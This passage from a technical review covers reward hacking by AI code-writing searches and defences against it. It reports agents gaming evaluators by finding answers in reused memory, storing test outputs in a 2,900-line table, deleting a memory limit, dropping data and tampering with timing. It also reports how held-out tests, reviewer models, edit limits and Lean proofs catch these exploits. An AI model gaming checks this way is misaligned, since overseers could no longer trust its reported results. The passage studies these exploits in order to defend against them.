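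Baronio and colleagues ran each new kernel before the PyTorch reference to stop kernels from picking up the right answer in reused memory. This repair was better than any rule because it works however the kernel is written, so nobody has to recognise the trick in the code.

In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a simple syntax check lets through. Their basic check only confirms that a program contains a Triton kernel. The full check adds a rule-based tool that looks for calls to the kernel and for reliance on PyTorch. It also adds a reviewer model, Qwen3-235B, that judges whether the kernel does the task. The table shows the percentage of KernelBench problems for which at least one of ten attempts counted as correct. Level 1 problems have a single operation, and Level 2 problems combine several.

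| Model | Level 1, basic | Level 1, full | Level 2, basic | Level 2, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL (DeepSeek-R1 version) | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 | 73 | 63 | 65 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87 | 81 | 81 | 15 |

AutoTriton, an earlier model trained to write Triton, passed the basic check on almost every Level 2 problem and the full check on almost none. Woo and colleagues emphasise that their own model's score barely drops between the two checks on Level 1, but it drops 54 points on Level 2. They also trained the model against the full check, so its score on that check may overstate its ability.

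These drops combine the effects of the rule-based tool and the reviewer, so they don't show how many exploits only the reviewer caught. Some rejected programs might also be useful. On a Level 2 problem, for example, a program could leave the convolution to PyTorch and speed up the remaining steps with a real kernel.

### Gains that disappear on held-out tasks

Held-out tests can reveal a problem even when nobody knows which trick caused it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) used them to check 100-step searches in which an agent edited code, ran a visible evaluation and built on the candidates that scored well. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, while the hidden score was the training speed of a whole model that used the kernel. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, which covers scheduling, packing and similar tasks, the hidden score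 came from a larger set of test cases.

A run counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. This happened in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs. On KernelBench, the gap between the visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

These figures show that a visible gain can mean little after a long search, but they are not exploit rates in the usual sense. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, which measurement noise could hide. On ALE-Bench, the label means overfitting to the visible cases, which may leave nothing suspicious in the code.

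The same study tested a simple form of review. The model writing the programs reviewed the search's history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If so, a warning went into later prompts, but the program kept its score.

| When the model reviewed itself | Hacking on KernelBench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| after 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
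| after 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| after 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| after each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, and there is no obvious reason for the difference, so the result may not repeat. Reviewing each new best score had the largest effect on both benchmarks, but in opposite directions. The ALE-Bench figures come from only ten problems. But a reviewer has little to find when the problem is overfitting, and a warning that does not change the score does not make the search more likely to drop the program.

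*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied a similar design to successive versions of an agent whose software the search kept rewriting. Reward hacking declined across these versions on 38 held-out combinations of kernel and training task, although the search had selected the agents on other kinds of task. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the decline.

Either held-out tests or a reviewer would have caught the worst case described in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). A search for a C compiler first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search then selected a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

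Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, a program handled each feature separately and failed when a task combined them. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. A reviewer might notice the missing connections between features, but it would be reporting poor engineering rather than an exploit.

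### Limiting what a program can change

A search can also prevent some exploits by limiting how much code the writing model can edit. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied OpenEvolve and two similar systems to ten problems in computer systems research. They saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it made small edits to a marked block.

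In a task to place AI models on graphics processors, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes, but a full rewrite left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%.

Cheng and colleagues don't report exploit rates for the two kinds of edit. Their examples suggest that protecting certain code matters more than keeping edits small. The memory limit would have been safe if it had been outside the marked block, and the deletion in the cache search was an exploit even though it removed only five characters.

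Restricting edits can keep a search stuck in a poor design, because escaping it may take a large rewrite. Cheng and colleagues recommend first removing any code that doesn't have to evolve, then starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Small edits also leave the reviewer less to read.

An evaluator can also let the program change anything and then overwrite the parts that must stay fixed. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used a modified OpenEvolve to speed up the training of a small language model. At run time, their evaluator inserted its own data and its own loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors, so a program could gain nothing by substituting easier ones. The best program reached the required loss in 172.7 seconds, against 175.2 for the record at the time. However, overwriting the loss function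 also prevents the search from discovering a better one.

### What a proof can replace

For kernels, machine-checked proofs can now replace some of a reviewer's work and give much more certainty. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference on every allowed input. The proof checker Lean verifies each step, so a model's mistake makes the proof fail instead of letting a false theorem through.

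With GLM 5.3 writing the proofs, LARK verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five kernels that combined operations. It rejected all 42 kernels into which the researchers had inserted an error. It also verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used software. In the tenth it found a data race, in which one thread reads memory that another may be changing. The kernel discards the value it reads, so no test had detected the race.

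A proof would have settled the hinge-loss case, because that kernel's formula differs from the reference on general inputs. Such a proof could replace both the reviewer's attempt to trace the arithmetic and most tests on new inputs.

Several exploits would survive a proof. The theorem doesn't cover speed, so it doesn't rule out a trick in the surrounding Python program that stops the clock early. If the task is flawed, a proof confirms the flawed answer. For example, the softmax kernel that always writes 1 is correct for every input. LARK calculates with exact numbers, so ordinary tests still have to check for rounding errors. It also doesn't rule out writes beyond the memory assigned to the kernel, which a kernel could use to tamper with the evaluator.

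A failed proof isn't a reason to flag a kernel either. For two of the 12 single-operation kernels in PTX, no model could verify the code, although nothing suggested that it was wrong. Opus 5.5 used an average of 107 million input tokens per proof, more than twice the budget of an entire Vesper run. With token use that high, proofs make sense for a few kernels that someone is about to deploy.

### Should the reviewer's verdict decide?

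Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a model's verdict should advise and not decide. The argument comes from several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one case, agents found stored answers and passed every test, when their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi's remedy is a strict order of authority. The system applies a change only if

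M = 1 and T = 1,

where M is the result of the mechanical checks and T is the verdict of a language model. It keeps the change only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall.

Under this rule, the model does more than advise. It can block a change that passes the mechanical checks, though it can't override a failed check. Vesper's reviewer similarly can reject a program but can't raise its score.

Some judgments have no mechanical substitute, so Wahi reserves the model for questions such as whether a new rule generalises or only memorises the examples. If a reviewer finds an exploit that no test or other check catches, but its verdict has no effect, the exploit stays in the search.

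Mechanical checks can also miss problems that a reader would notice at once. In an early version of Wahi's system, a change replaced all of a judge's grading instructions with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving grades, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference grades than the judge's own grades had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the change.

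Purely advisory review works well in LARK, where a model diagnoses failed proofs and suggests what to try next, but only Lean can accept a kernel. The model called a correct kernel faulty three times, and a second model disputed 11 of the 20 verdicts it reviewed. Such errors could waste a run but couldn't get a bad kernel accepted. Most evolutionary searches have no equivalent of Lean to make the final decision.

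A sensible compromise is to suspend a flagged program from parent selection until a person or a new test determines whether it exploits the evaluator. The reviewer's approval should never override a failed test or raise a program's score. False alarms then cause some delay, and the exploits the reviewer misses leave the search no worse off than it would be without a reviewer.

### An order of checks

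The cheapest and most predictable checks should come first:

1. Before running a candidate, compare the protected code and apply the static checks. This costs almost nothing and can stop tampering before it corrupts other scores.
2. Run the candidate where it can't reach the evaluator, vary the inputs, and reject impossible scores, such as circle packings above the known bound.
3. Have a reviewer read the survivors that score well enough to become parents.
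4. Have a person examine flagged programs that would matter to the search, and every program that sets a record, whether or not the reviewer flagged it, since a missed exploit tends to rise to the top.
5. Turn each confirmed exploit into a permanent test.

The second step could include Wahi's "canary" cases, which are tests that no legitimate program can pass, such as one with a deliberately wrong expected answer. Passing one is evidence of cheating. It must not raise the program's score, or the search would reward cheating.

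A rough calculation shows the benefit of this order. The earlier example had 1,000 candidates, 80 of them exploits, and a reviewer that missed 10% of exploits and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest programs. Suppose the mechanical checks catch 50 of the exploits, and the other 30 score well enough to become parents, along with 170 honest programs. At about 3 cents per review, as in Vesper, the results would be as follows.

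| | Reviews | Cost | Flags | Flags that are right | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | $30 | 104 | 69% | 8 |
| Mechanical checks first | 200 | $6 | 33 | 82% | 3 |

The larger saving is in people's time, since they examine 33 flags instead of 104. The estimate of three misses is probably too low, because exploits that get past the mechanical checks may be harder for the reviewer to recognise. If the reviewer missed 30% of them, nine would get through. A reviewer that checked everything would miss those nine too, and perhaps some of the 50 easier ones.

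Held-out tests also belong at the fourth step. They added little to what a good reviewer found on *EvilGenie*'s short contest programs, but they exposed faulty kernels on KernelBench.

The new test in the fifth step has to be applied to programs already in the database, because their scores came from the flawed evaluator. Otherwise, a program with an old exploit could keep scoring higher than every new program that doesn't exploit the evaluator. Once a test affects the score, the search will start to optimise against it, so some tests should always be kept out of the search.
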